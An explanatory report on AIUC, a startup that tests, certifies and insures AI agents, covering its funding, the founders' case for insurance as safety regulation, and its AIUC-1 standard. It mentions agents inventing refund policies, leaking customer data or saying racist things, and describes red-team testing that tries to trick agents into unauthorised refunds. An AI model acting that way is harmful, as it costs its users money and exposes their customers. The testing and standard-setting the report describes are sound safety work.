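# AIUC's $15 million seed round and the case for insuring AI agents

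## What is AIUC, who invested in it, and on what terms?

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, certifies them against its own safety standard and sells liability insurance for the harm they do. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human supervision. A customer-service agent, for example, can read a complaint, decide that it is justified and send a refund. AIUC's three founders started the company in 2024 and worked on it out of public view until 23 July 2025, when they announced that they had raised $15 million from investors.

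AIUC set out to overcome what it saw as corporate buyers' hesitation about AI agents. In the launch press release, *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M* (AIUC, 2025), the founders wrote that businesses hold back because they do not know which agents to trust or who will answer for a failure. Konrad (2025), in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*, asked more bluntly who pays the bill. The answer is often unclear because several companies can stand behind one agent. One firm trains the underlying model, another builds the agent on top of it, and a third offers the agent to its customers. If the agent promises a refund that nobody authorised, each firm can blame the others. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, quoted John Bautista, a partner at the law firm Orrick, on the "legal ambiguities that hold up adoption".

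Bautista helped to create AIUC's standard, and most of the evidence for the hesitation comes from people with a similar stake. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, told VentureBeat that companies fear a chatbot that spews Nazi propaganda, invents a refund policy or discriminates against job applicants. In the interview for Sourcery's *Nat Friedman Leads $15M Seed in AIUC*, he said corporate customers often ask for a kill switch, a way to stop a misbehaving agent at once. Startup founders, whom AIUC hoped to win as customers, were less sure they needed its certificate, and Konrad found their reactions mixed in the week of the launch.

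AIUC uses the vocabulary of insurance, in which underwriting means judging a risk to decide whether to insure it, at what price and on what conditions. The price is the premium. The carrier is the insurance company that pays the claims, and it is often not the firm that designs or sells the policy. Suppose an AI sales agent leaks customers' personal details, which Goldman listed among the accidents AIUC's insurance could cover. The agent's maker would have paid a premium in advance, and the carrier would pay for the damage up to the policy limit, the most the policy will pay. The carrier would not pay if the policy contained an exclusion, a clause that removes that kind of loss from the cover.

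AIUC does not plan to pay claims with its own money. Kvist told VentureBeat that "the balance sheets of the big insurers" would back the policies, though at launch the company was still working out partnerships with those insurers. The $15 million was therefore for running the company. It would have been a small reserve for claims, since a few large lawsuits could use it up.

### The founders

Kvist joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. He was its first product and go-to-market hire, working on turning the models into products customers would buy. He also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. He told VentureBeat that he left Anthropic because he is motivated by the question of how society will deal with a technology that is "washing over us".

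Rajiv Dattani was a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, where he led work for the global insurance sector. He then became chief operating officer of METR, a research nonprofit that evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Brandon Wang, the chief technology officer, previously founded a consumer underwriting business, which judges the risks of individual people. He is also a Thiel Fellow, meaning he received a grant from the investor Peter Thiel's foundation for young people who skip or leave university.

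Nearly all of this comes from AIUC's press release. Insurance Journal (2025) and other trade outlets printed the biographies in almost the same words. Gallin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15m seed round*, added experience at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, without saying which founder had it. The careers cover selling and testing AI models, insurance consulting, and consumer underwriting. None of the published biographies describes anyone who has run a business liability insurer, whose claims can be large and take years to settle. That gap fits the plan to let established insurers pay claims, and it makes AIUC dependent on them.

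### The seed round

A seed round is a young company's first substantial sale of shares to investors. One investor, the lead, usually negotiates the price and main conditions, and the rest join on similar terms. According to the press release, Nat Friedman led AIUC's round through his investment firm, NFDG, and the venture capital firms Emergence and Terrain took part. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also invested, as did former chief information security officers of Google Cloud and the database company MongoDB, whom AIUC did not name. Chief information security officers typically have to approve new software before a large company gives it access to customer data, so these investors once held the same kind of job as the people AIUC's certificate has to convince.

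AIUC has not been consistent about who led the round. The press release lists only Friedman, but AIUC described the $15 million as "led by Nat Friedman, Emergence & Terrain" in a job advertisement on Emergence Capital's careers site. The wording may just be a courtesy to two large backers, but it would matter if either had helped set the terms. The company was small when it posted the advertisement, which was for its first engineer, who would work directly with the three founders.

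Friedman's interest went back to his time as chief executive of GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Under him, GitHub launched Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Kvist told Goldman that Friedman's customers were wary of Copilot because of "all these IP risks", meaning intellectual property. Copilot had learned from code that other people had published. If it reproduced a protected passage and a customer shipped that passage in a product, its owner might sue the customer. Friedman had been looking for an AI insurance startup for a couple of years when he met the founders, and after a 90-minute pitch he said he wanted to invest.

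Kvist's account of Friedman's motives is plausible, though Goldman's article doesn't quote Friedman himself. The Copilot story also includes an alternative to insurance. In 2023 Microsoft, which owns GitHub, promised to defend paying customers against copyright claims over Copilot's output, as long as they kept its filters on. Such a promise is credible from a company of Microsoft's size but not from a startup with a few million dollars in the bank, so the startup's customers have the most reason to want an outside insurer.

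Friedman invested in June 2025, according to Goldman, and then joined Meta's new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. By the time AIUC announced the round in July, its lead investor had joined or was about to join a company that develops AI models. Mann's company also develops them. This mattered little for AIUC's first business, which was with firms that build agents. But AIUC wrote in the same job advertisement that it eventually planned to do the same work for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which agents run. It would then be judging the products of companies that its shareholders had helped to found or worked for.

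The Cosmos Institute's introduction to *What Will You Build For*, its interview with Kvist, describes AIUC as "backed by Cosmos Ventures", an investor not named in the launch announcement. The introduction gives no amount, date or round. AIUC's list of seed investors ends with "and others", so Cosmos may have invested in that round, but it may equally have invested earlier or later.

Gallin reported, on AIUC's word, that the round was "the largest seed round in insurance history". AIUC left this claim out of its press release, and Gallin did not compare the round with any other. The ranking also depends on what counts as an insurance company, since AIUC leaves others to bear the risk, and on what counts as a seed round, a label that companies choose for themselves. The round's rank is therefore unsettled, but it matters little.

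### Valuation, ownership and legal form

AIUC disclosed the amount, the lead investor and some of the other participants, but not the valuation, the class of shares investors received, or whether any of them took a board seat. Goldman's article, the fullest account of the deal, also omits these details, and nobody has published how much each investor contributed.

The missing terms determine what investors received for their $15 million. Venture investors usually take preferred shares. If the company is sold, these shares commonly entitle them to get their money back before the founders receive anything. A board seat brings a vote on budgets and on who runs the company. At AIUC, it could also bring influence over how strict to make a standard, a sensitive choice because the companies that must meet the standard are also AIUC's customers.

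A figure for the valuation does exist. Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a profile in a commercial database of private investments, puts AIUC at $57.43 million post-money. A post-money valuation is the value put on a company immediately after new investment, with the new money included. Taking away the $15 million leaves $42.43 million as the implied value of the company just before the investors paid. If the whole $15 million bought new shares at that price, the investors' combined stake was:

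$15 million ÷ $57.43 million = 0.261, or about 26%

The founders, their employees and any earlier backers would have kept the other 74%.

The condition in that calculation matters because startups often raise some money early through notes that turn into shares at a discount in the next round. As a hypothetical example, if $5 million of the $15 million had come in through notes with a 20% discount, those notes would have bought shares worth $6.25 million at the new price. Together with the other $10 million, the investors would have held $16.25 million out of $57.43 million, or about 28%. The answer is more sensitive to the valuation. The original calculation gives 30% at a $50 million valuation and 20% at $75 million.

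Preqin does not show where its $57.43 million valuation came from, and the same profile misspells Dattani's name, leaves Wang out of the list of founders and places the company in West Sacramento. The figure is precise enough that Preqin could have calculated it from a share price and share count in corporate filings, but an automated estimate could look just as exact. It is reasonable to use the figure for a rough idea of the investors' stake, but unwise to quote it as a term of the deal.

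US companies that sell shares privately commonly file a short notice called Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. The form is due within 15 days of the first sale. It lists the date of that sale and the amount sold, so it could show whether all $15 million arrived in June, but it has no field for the valuation. The coverage of AIUC's launch cites no such filing, and some startups lawfully avoid one by relying on a different exemption from the registration rules.

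There is better support for the legal name Preqin gives the company, Caliber Labs, PBC. Caliber Labs does business as AIUC, and TrademarkDir's *AIUC Trademark*, a listing of US trademark records, names it as the owner of the AIUC mark. It applied for the mark on 30 March 2026 from an address on Market Street in San Francisco and gave the launch date, 23 July 2025, as the first use of the name. *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a profile of the firm by its investor Emergence Capital, also supports Preqin's founding year of 2024.

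PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. In Delaware, where most venture-backed US companies register, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. Directors have wide freedom in how they strike this balance, and only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the stock can sue to enforce the duty. Anthropic has the same legal form. AIUC certifies the safety of its own customers' products, and this form allows its directors to turn down profitable work that would involve lenient certification, but doesn't oblige them to. AIUC's announcement of the round mentioned neither this status nor the purpose named in its charter.

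### Later fundraising

More than a year after the launch, Neely (2026), an Australian technology adviser, wrote in *AIUC $40m*, a post of 22 September, that AIUC "has raised $40 million". He cited an episode of *Latent Space*, a podcast about AI engineering, with Kvist as the guest. He did not name any investors or say when or in which round the money was raised.

His phrase could mean that AIUC has raised $40 million since its founding, about $25 million of it after the seed round, or that it raised $40 million in a new round, for a total of about $55 million. AIUC's job advertisements are weak evidence of the timing. *Wildcard*, an undated advertisement, still gave $15 million as the amount raised. It seems to be later than the advertisement for a first engineer, since it describes a team that already included people from the AI companies Weights & Biases and Perplexity. Any new money therefore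 probably arrived, or became public, after AIUC had begun to hire.

On either reading, new shares will have reduced the seed investors' 26% stake, if that figure was ever right, unless they bought more. The only source for the $40 million is one secondhand post, so the original $15 million is the only sum with named investors.

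## Why do the founders think insurance can make AI safer?

On 15 July 2025, eight days before the launch, AIUC's founders explained their reasoning in an essay, *Underwriting Superintelligence*. They argue that because an insurer loses money when an agent it covers fails, it wants an audit before selling a policy. In the audit, an examiner checks the agent and the company behind it. The examiner needs a standard, which is a written list of risks to test for and safeguards to look for. A company that passes can show its certificate to hesitant customers and ask for cheaper or broader insurance, which gives competitors a reason to seek the same certificate. The founders call this loop the incentive flywheel, because insurance, audits and standards each create demand for the others. AIUC wrote AIUC-1, its standard for agents, to start the loop.

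The founders prefer insurance to regulation because they expect governments to be too slow. Two of them, Dattani and Kvist, made the case again in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, written with Cristian Trout, a policy researcher who later joined AIUC's staff. They argued that official rules would either restrict AI too broadly or quickly go out of date, while an insurer can revise its conditions each time a policy is renewed. AI companies can revise their voluntary safety commitments just as fast, but the founders object that a company faces no penalty for breaking its own promise, whereas an insurer that overlooks the broken promise may have to pay for the resulting damage.

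The carrier holds that financial stake, so AIUC's incentive to be strict depends on its contracts with carriers. The plan also relies on the law, since a liability insurer pays only for harm its customer is legally responsible for. If courts or legislatures shield the makers of agents from liability, their insurers have few claims to prevent. Governments would still have to decide who is liable, even if insurers wrote the detailed safety rules.

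### Premiums, coverage and the value of a safeguard

The founders' essay called for $500 billion of AI insurance coverage by 2030, but Goldman's article in Fortune (2025) reported a $500 billion market. Coverage is the most insurers would pay if every policy paid out to its limit. Market size normally means the premiums insurers collect in a year, which are far smaller.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts typical premiums for technology errors and omissions insurance at 0.3% to 3% of the policy limit. This insurance pays when a technology product or service fails a customer, so it is a fair guide to the price of covering agents. At those rates, $500 billion of coverage would bring in $1.5 billion to $15 billion a year in premiums. Premiums of $500 billion would be about half of what all US property and casualty insurers collect, and even at 3% they would imply almost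 $17 trillion of coverage. The essay's target of $500 billion in coverage is ambitious, but the $500 billion market figure appears to come from confusing coverage with premiums.

An invented example illustrates how a premium could reward safety. Suppose an agent handles one million customer conversations a year and makes one costly error in every 100,000, at $2,000 each. The expected loss is:

10 errors × $2,000 = $20,000 a year

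The insurer also has to cover its staff, sales costs, reserves and profit. If claims make up 60% of the premium, the price is:

$20,000 ÷ 0.60 = about $33,300 a year

A safeguard that halves the errors would halve the expected loss, and if the insurer passed on the whole benefit, the seller would save about $16,700 a year. The discount alone would justify a safeguard that cost $10,000 a year, but not one that cost $25,000. An audit could cost a small seller more than its entire premium. For the flywheel to work for such a company, the main incentive would have to be the customers a certificate attracts, with the discount as a minor benefit.

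### The historical precedents

The founders say insurers have improved safety before, beginning with Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, the Philadelphia Contributionship, in 1752. Their essay calls it America's first fire insurer, and the later opinion piece by Trout and colleagues calls it the first fire insurance mutual, meaning an insurer owned by its policyholders. Both claims are wrong, because property owners in Charleston, South Carolina, had formed a mutual fire insurer in the 1730s, which was ruined by a fire in the town in 1740. Franklin's company is the oldest that survives. It inspected houses and charged more for dangerous ones, as the founders' argument requires, but in 1781 it also stopped insuring houses with trees in front, because they got in the way of firefighters. Owners who wanted to keep their trees set up a rival insurer, so the refusal protected Franklin's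 company without making those houses safer.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is a better match for AIUC. Fire insurers in Chicago backed its founding in 1894, when electric wiring was causing fires that few people understood. UL tested equipment and wrote standards, and insurers came to require its mark as a condition of cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which Kvist and Dattani co-wrote with employees of insurers, universities and AI companies, notes that governments later wrote the mark into law. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar route for model codes, which insurers reinforce by grading how strictly each community enforces them. However, a lamp that passes in the laboratory will behave in much the same way in a house, which makes it easier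 to test than an agent that can change overnight when its developer updates the underlying model.

The car safety example is weaker than the founders suggest. US insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and Trout, Dattani and Kvist credited it with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Deaths fell from about 18 per 100 million miles driven in 1925 to 1.7 in 1997, but they had already fallen to about 5 by 1960, so roughly four-fifths of the improvement came before the Institute could have had much effect. Trout also repeated a claim that insurers developed crashworthiness tests long before the federal traffic safety agency did. However, the government began publishing crash test results for car buyers in 1979, 16 years before the Institute began its own crash ratings in 1995.

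Law accounts for much of the later improvement, though nobody can measure its share exactly. Charles Kahane, of the federal agency, estimated in 2015 that vehicle technologies linked to federal standards had saved about 613,000 lives since 1960, more than half of them through seat belts. Manufacturers had introduced some of these technologies before the rules required them, but belt use rose sharply only after states began making it compulsory in 1984. Insurers helped bring about some of the law, winning a Supreme Court case in 1983 against the government's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic belts. Their record on cars is better evidence that insurers can help regulators than that they can replace them.

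The founders also wrote, incorrectly, that private insurance fully covered the cleanup after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The cleanup cost about $1 billion, of which the plant's property insurance paid $300 million. The owner, other utilities, the federal government and two states supplied most of the rest. Private insurers did pay the public's liability claims, about $71 million including legal costs, and the founders may have had these in mind.

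### Moral hazard and missing loss data

Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else will bear the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. In the invented example, an uninsured seller that halves its errors avoids $10,000 of expected losses. If the insurer cannot observe the improvement and keeps charging $33,300, an insured seller gains nothing from it. Insurers respond with inspections, prices that depend on safeguards, and deductibles, which are the part of each loss that the customer must pay.

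These measures have had mixed results. Trout cited strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful, but also a study in which drivers who accepted monitoring by their insurer became 30% safer. He found a more troubling pattern in liability insurance, where insurers can lower their payments by preventing harm or by making it harder to prove. Some cyber insurers have helped clients hire lawyers who keep damaging findings hidden. For AI agents, such advice could reduce claims while keeping other companies from learning about a dangerous fault.

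To price an agent by its safety, an insurer also has to know how often it will fail and how much each failure will cost. Insurers usually learn this from past claims, but few exist for AI agents. On an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* that shares the essay's title, *Underwriting Superintelligence*, Kvist and Dattani proposed filling the gap with data from red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Trout and his co-authors added in the 2026 report that old claims would soon be a poor guide anyway, because the length of task an agent can complete was doubling about every four months.

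Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* gives the main reason for doubt. A test's error rate can change with the questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business using the model. The author had seen no public demonstration that such scores predict how often losses occur, how large they are and how they add up across many customers.

The invented example helps explain why this is hard. A tester who sees no errors can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. To show with that confidence that the agent makes fewer than one costly error per 100,000 conversations, the tester would need about 300,000 realistic conversations without one. Red teaming finds weaknesses much faster, but it does not measure how often ordinary customers will run into them, so it is better suited to ranking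 agents or rejecting bad ones than to setting an exact premium.

For rarer and larger events, insurers could estimate the damage from imagined cases. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, an article for the policy magazine AI Frontiers, Carpenter (2026) pointed to a yearly US Treasury exercise in which insurers estimate what they would have to pay after a hypothetical terrorist attack. The 2026 scenario included a hijacked cargo plane exploding over data centres in Virginia. Insurers above a modest size must take part, and at least 90% respond. Carpenter wants the same exercise for severe AI risks. It would help insurers estimate how much they could lose in a given disaster, but they would still have to guess how likely the disaster was.

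### Losses too large for private insurers

Insurance works best when losses are independent, so that many customers' premiums can pay for a few customers' accidents. The Charleston insurer failed because its policyholders' houses could all burn at once. AI agents have a similar weakness because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to the 2026 report. If 1,000 sellers matched the invented example, together they would pay about $33 million in premiums and expect $20 million in losses. If they shared a model, and a faulty update made errors ten times as common for a year, their losses would rise to $200 million.

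A catastrophe could be far larger. According to the report, private markets could absorb losses in the low tens of billions of dollars with difficulty, and Trout put the limit at about $20 billion. The report proposed government help for anything much bigger, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure. It also conceded that insurers struggle to price or control criminal misuse, but Trout, Dattani and Kvist had cited terrorists building biological weapons with AI as one of the dangers that made insurance necessary.

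The founders' model for sharing such losses is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for US nuclear accidents. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of harm to the public. If that runs out, every reactor operator in the country must contribute to a second layer. The 2026 report put this layer at about $13 billion, while the founders' essay put the scheme at $16 billion. The figures probably differ because they date from different times, and regulators raise the operators' maximum contribution with inflation. Government support beyond these two layers is less certain than the word "backstop" suggests. The government phased out its original promise to indemnify operators, and the law now caps their liability and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims beyond the cap.

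In their essay, the founders proposed that private markets cover at least the first $10 billion of losses from an AI catastrophe, with government cover above that. This is within Trout's estimate of what insurers could bear, but about 20 times what they supply under Price-Anderson, where nuclear operators provide most of the money. A similar scheme for AI would probably need AI companies to contribute heavily to one another's losses. Stetler (2025) independently proposed a similar design in *Reinsuring AI*, with compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers).

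Catastrophe bonds are another possible source of money. Investors put up money in advance, earn interest, and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends such bonds for risks that ordinary insurance cannot handle. The other 2026 report gives a less favorable assessment, because the full sum must sit in reserve, which makes the cover expensive. These bonds supply only about 0.5% of coverage in the cyber market. Investors would also need someone to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is.

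### When insurance reduces harm

Trout's paper of December 2025 is the most careful attempt by anyone at AIUC to work out when insurance makes an industry safer. The paper bears the company's name, but *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) states in a note that he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it. He argued that insurers' efforts to prevent losses can outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages, but only where companies were taking too little care to begin with.

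A company may take too little care partly because it does not receive the full benefit of its precautions. In the version republished by the Institute for Law & AI, Trout gave the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. Its owner has no financial reason to consider that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. Safety research at an AI company can likewise help its competitors. Trout added that competition may push companies to release models too soon, that confident founders tend to dismiss rare disasters, and that companies may expect the government to rescue them.

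He expected insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the customer. Customers who suffer from a bad product can complain, warn others or buy elsewhere, so its maker already has a reason to improve it. Someone whose hospital loses power because of another company's AI has no such influence. Companies also learn what to fix from frequent accidents, but can easily ignore a rare catastrophe until it happens. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent spills had weak or even harmful effects on safety, but cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced accidents.

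Trout did not expect the right market to form on its own, because overconfident companies buy too little insurance and insurers avoid new risks that could ruin them. He wanted governments to require a few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer. The law would bar them from using a pure captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company. He thought a broader requirement for many businesses, with coverage limits of around $100 million and many exclusions, would do less good. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also supports compulsory liability insurance for developers, arguing that insurers with money at stake would demand accurate safety ratings.

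AIUC began with routine agent failures such as false refunds and bad advice, and Trout's analysis places most of these among the small product accidents where insurance has the least room to improve safety. But Trout accepted that an insurer can help buyers recognise a safe product when they cannot judge it themselves, and AIUC offers this service. Many agent sellers are also young companies that could not pay a large judgment, so liability law gives them less incentive to prevent accidents than it is meant to. Customers can restore some of that incentive by requiring insurance before they sign a contract.

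The 2026 report described insurance for agents as a "proving ground" for insuring the companies that build the underlying models. The tests and standards could carry over, but experience with thousands of small claims would be of little help in estimating the chance of one enormous loss. AIUC's early business can support the founders' case that insurance helps companies adopt AI. Their larger claim, that insurance can reduce catastrophic risk, depends on insuring model developers, a market that AIUC did not enter at its launch.

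### A mutual insurer for frontier AI companies

By September 2026, two of the founders were proposing a mutual insurer for that larger market. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, written with Trout and Kvist, Dattani (2026) called for the insurer to be owned by frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced general-purpose models. The members would have money at stake in one another's accidents, and through the mutual they would enforce common safety standards, review one another's incidents and pool safety research. The paper argued that ordinary lawsuits could not do this job, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements between lawyers, without an expert investigation.

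The model again comes from nuclear power, where US operators own a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited that covers damage to their own plants. In the 2026 report, Trout and his co-authors wrote that it played a critical part in the industry's effective self-regulation. A company that takes too many risks has to answer to competitors who understand its technology and will share the cost of its losses. Trout found in his earlier paper that mutuals account for nearly all the best-known cases in which insurers improved safety.

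However, a mutual of AI companies would have very few members. If five equal members shared a $10 billion loss, each would owe $2 billion, and since they build similar systems, several might suffer losses at the same time. The mutual would therefore be more useful for disciplining its members than for spreading risk, and it would still need outside insurers and a government backstop.

A mutual could also become less strict with its members. Under the usual negligence rule, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, often by comparing it with the rest of its industry. Trout warned in 2025 that an insurer covering a whole industry might then prefer to keep standards low, because a higher standard would make more of its customers liable. He proposed strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Without strict liability, a mutual could end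 up setting the lenient standard that courts use to judge its own members.

AI companies may not form a mutual voluntarily. From 1975, US law required nuclear operators to share the cost of a large accident, but Trout noted that they created their mutual only after Three Mile Island. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI companies jointly responsible for losses that one of them could not pay, which might push them to organise sooner. A separate article in Lawfare favoured a self-regulatory body under federal supervision, like the one that oversees US stockbrokers. Membership would be compulsory, and the government could change the rules. This would give the public a check on lenient standards that a member-run mutual would lack, but would also bring back some of the government control that the founders had hoped to avoid.

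## How do AIUC's standard, audits and insurance work, and who checks AIUC?

A company that sells an AI agent can apply to AIUC for a certificate and, if the agent passes, buy insurance for it. For example, a company might want to sell a bank a customer-service agent that answers complaints and issues refunds. The bank wants outside evidence that the agent will not give money away or reveal customers' records, and the company pays for that evidence. AIUC tests the agent, an auditor examines the company's safeguards, and an insurer takes on the risk if the company also buys a policy.

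### From application to certificate

The first step is scoping. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that carries out these audits, the maker and the auditor define which product to assess, who is responsible for it and how it is built. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, advises companies with several agents to start with the riskiest (*What is AIUC-1?*, 2026). For the refund agent, a useful scope would name the underlying model, the agent's instructions, the customer records it can read and the payment tool it can use.

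AIUC's staff then compare the maker's policies, technical documents and safeguards with the standard and help the maker add whatever is missing. If nothing limits the size of a refund, the maker would add a cap at this stage.

Next, AIUC tries to make the agent fail. Kvist told VentureBeat that testers try thousands of times to get a customer-service agent to say something racist, give an undeserved refund, or leak another customer's data. The audit comes last. Sensiba says an auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, among other things, so written policies alone should not be enough.

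AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate itself, according to its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally. Schellman estimates that the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns every year.

### What AIUC-1 requires

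AIUC attached the full text of its standard to the same submission. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in force, after AIUC merged two others into existing ones earlier that year. They cover six areas: data and privacy (8 requirements), security (10), safety (12), reliability (4), accountability (15) and society (2). The requirements are divided into about 180 controls, the specific measures an auditor looks for. Roughly two-thirds of these are things a company "should" do, and the rest are things it "may" do.

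Requirement D003, on unsafe tool calls, matters most for the refund agent. A tool call is when an agent operates other software, such as a payment system. The maker should restrict the agent to approved tools, check the details of each call before it goes through, cap the number and value of transactions, and log everything. Under D004, an outside tester must try at least every three months to make the agent exceed those limits. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional, so a certified agent can pay refunds without anyone reviewing them first.

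Several other safeguards that a buyer might take for granted are also optional, according to AIUC's submission. These include flagging high-risk outputs for human review, monitoring the agent across categories of risk, and letting users pause or stop it. The last is surprising because corporate customers often ask Kvist for a kill switch. The compulsory plans for security breaches and harmful outputs list the ability to freeze the system as an example of a suitable measure, but a bank that insists on a stop button should ask for it separately.

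AIUC-1's two requirements on society cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are the dangers the founders use to justify their larger project. For each, the only "should" is to supply test results from the developer of the underlying model. Monitoring the agent for signs of such misuse is a "may". This is reasonable for an agent that handles refunds, whose maker can't test a model for knowledge of biological weapons, but it means AIUC-1 passes on model developers' own evidence about catastrophic risk and adds little to it.

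AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The July 2026 release contains two requirements aimed at coding agents, which write and run software. Under A008, which covers passwords, access keys and other secrets, the maker should detect secrets that users paste into a conversation, keep them out of the code the agent writes, and securely store any that the agent needs. Under B010, which covers the code itself, the agent should default to patterns that prevent common attacks on websites, use established login systems instead of inventing its own, and avoid risky dependencies, which are pieces of other people's software that a program relies on. AIUC suggests checking that any package the agent recommends exists, because models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can register an invented name and fill the package with malicious code.

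The standard changes so often that two certificates issued a year apart may be based on different requirements, so a buyer needs to know which release the auditor used.

### Comparison with SOC 2

Kvist calls AIUC-1 "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is an audit report that large companies often ask for before they give a software supplier their data. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, sets the criteria for it. A SOC 2 auditor checks whether a supplier controls access to its systems and handles data as promised, but does not try to trick an AI agent into paying a refund that isn't owed.

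| | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | AICPA | AIUC |
| Who examines the company | Licensed accounting firms | Audit firms accredited by AIUC |
| Who attacks the agent in tests | Nobody, as a rule | AIUC |
| What the company receives | An auditor's report and opinion | A certificate issued by AIUC |
| Repeat checks | Usually yearly | Yearly audit, quarterly tests |
| Connected insurance | None | Optional |

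AIUC-1 is therefore better suited to agents but has less outside supervision. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, drew the same contrast with ISO 42001 in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and it relies on accredited certification bodies. Zeltser considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents, and recommends that buyers ask for both certificates.

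His first concern is that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides what to submit, including which tools and data. A seller could certify a version of the refund agent that only drafts replies, then sell the bank a version that moves money. The certificate would be genuine, but the bank would learn little from it about the product it had bought. Zeltser advises buyers to be wary of a report that refers to "the agent" without naming its tools, model versions and data flows.

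AIUC accepted much of this in its submission to the Financial Stability Board. It said that a supplier's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has set up an agent safely in its own systems, and that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety. It also said that some changes should prompt a fresh assessment, including a new model version, new tools and new instructions. Makers of agents can change all three several times between quarterly tests.

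### The insurance

AIUC advertises policy limits of up to $50 million. Trout says technology errors and omissions insurance typically costs 0.3% to 3% of the limit per year. At those rates, a $50 million policy would cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million a year. The maker of a small refund agent would probably buy much less coverage.

AIUC's advertised cover includes data breaches, discriminatory hiring, intellectual property infringement and wrong automated decisions, according to VentureBeat, and Fortune added the example of a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, explains that a company buys cover for the three to five risks it considers most important. The refund agent's maker might choose false refunds and data leaks and leave out discrimination.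 A customer who hears that an agent is "insured" would need to know which risks the policy covers.

None of these descriptions mentions exclusions, which can matter more than the coverage limit. An AI policy might exclude fines, deliberate misuse by criminals, or a fault in a model that many companies share. Without the policy wording, an outsider cannot tell whether AIUC's insurance would cover the cases buyers fear most.

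A certificate does not automatically come with an insurance policy. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, wrote that certification and liability "arrive together" and that customers using a certified agent are insured. Drata, which sells compliance software, more cautiously describes AIUC-1 in *New Framework Support* (2026) as a voluntary standard that "can be paired with" insurance. Drata's description fits better with Kvist's account, in which companies choose and buy their cover.

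Other companies' money backs the policies, as AIUC had planned at its launch. TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers "currently hold the risk on their balance sheets", though it gives Nat Friedman's name as "Freeman", so its account needs some care. Stan reported that the cover for Lovable, which makes software that builds apps from a user's description, goes through Lloyd's of London. Risks at Lloyd's are accepted by separate groups of investors, called syndicates, so the Lloyd's name alone does not identify the carrier. ElevenLabs, AIUC's best-known insurance customer, mentioned only "leading insurers".

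### The first customers

At its launch, AIUC was already working with Ada, which makes customer-service agents, and Cognition, which makes a coding agent. Kvist said AIUC's independent tests had helped Ada win a contract with one of the five largest social media companies. This is the clearest early example of the service working as intended, although it comes from the seller. It is evidence for testing more than for insurance, because Kvist did not say that the social media company had asked for a policy.

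VentureBeat named Cognition as a client but didn't describe any test, certificate or sale. Stan's August 2026 article calls Lovable the first coding-agent platform certified under AIUC-1. This suggests that Cognition had not obtained a certificate in the first year, unless AIUC puts the two products in different categories.

Konrad found that startup founders' reactions ranged from optimism to cynicism about a "new racket" that startups would have to pay for. Ada's experience is compatible with both views. A certificate that wins a large contract is worth its price, but once most competitors have one, it becomes a routine expense that no longer gives a company an advantage.

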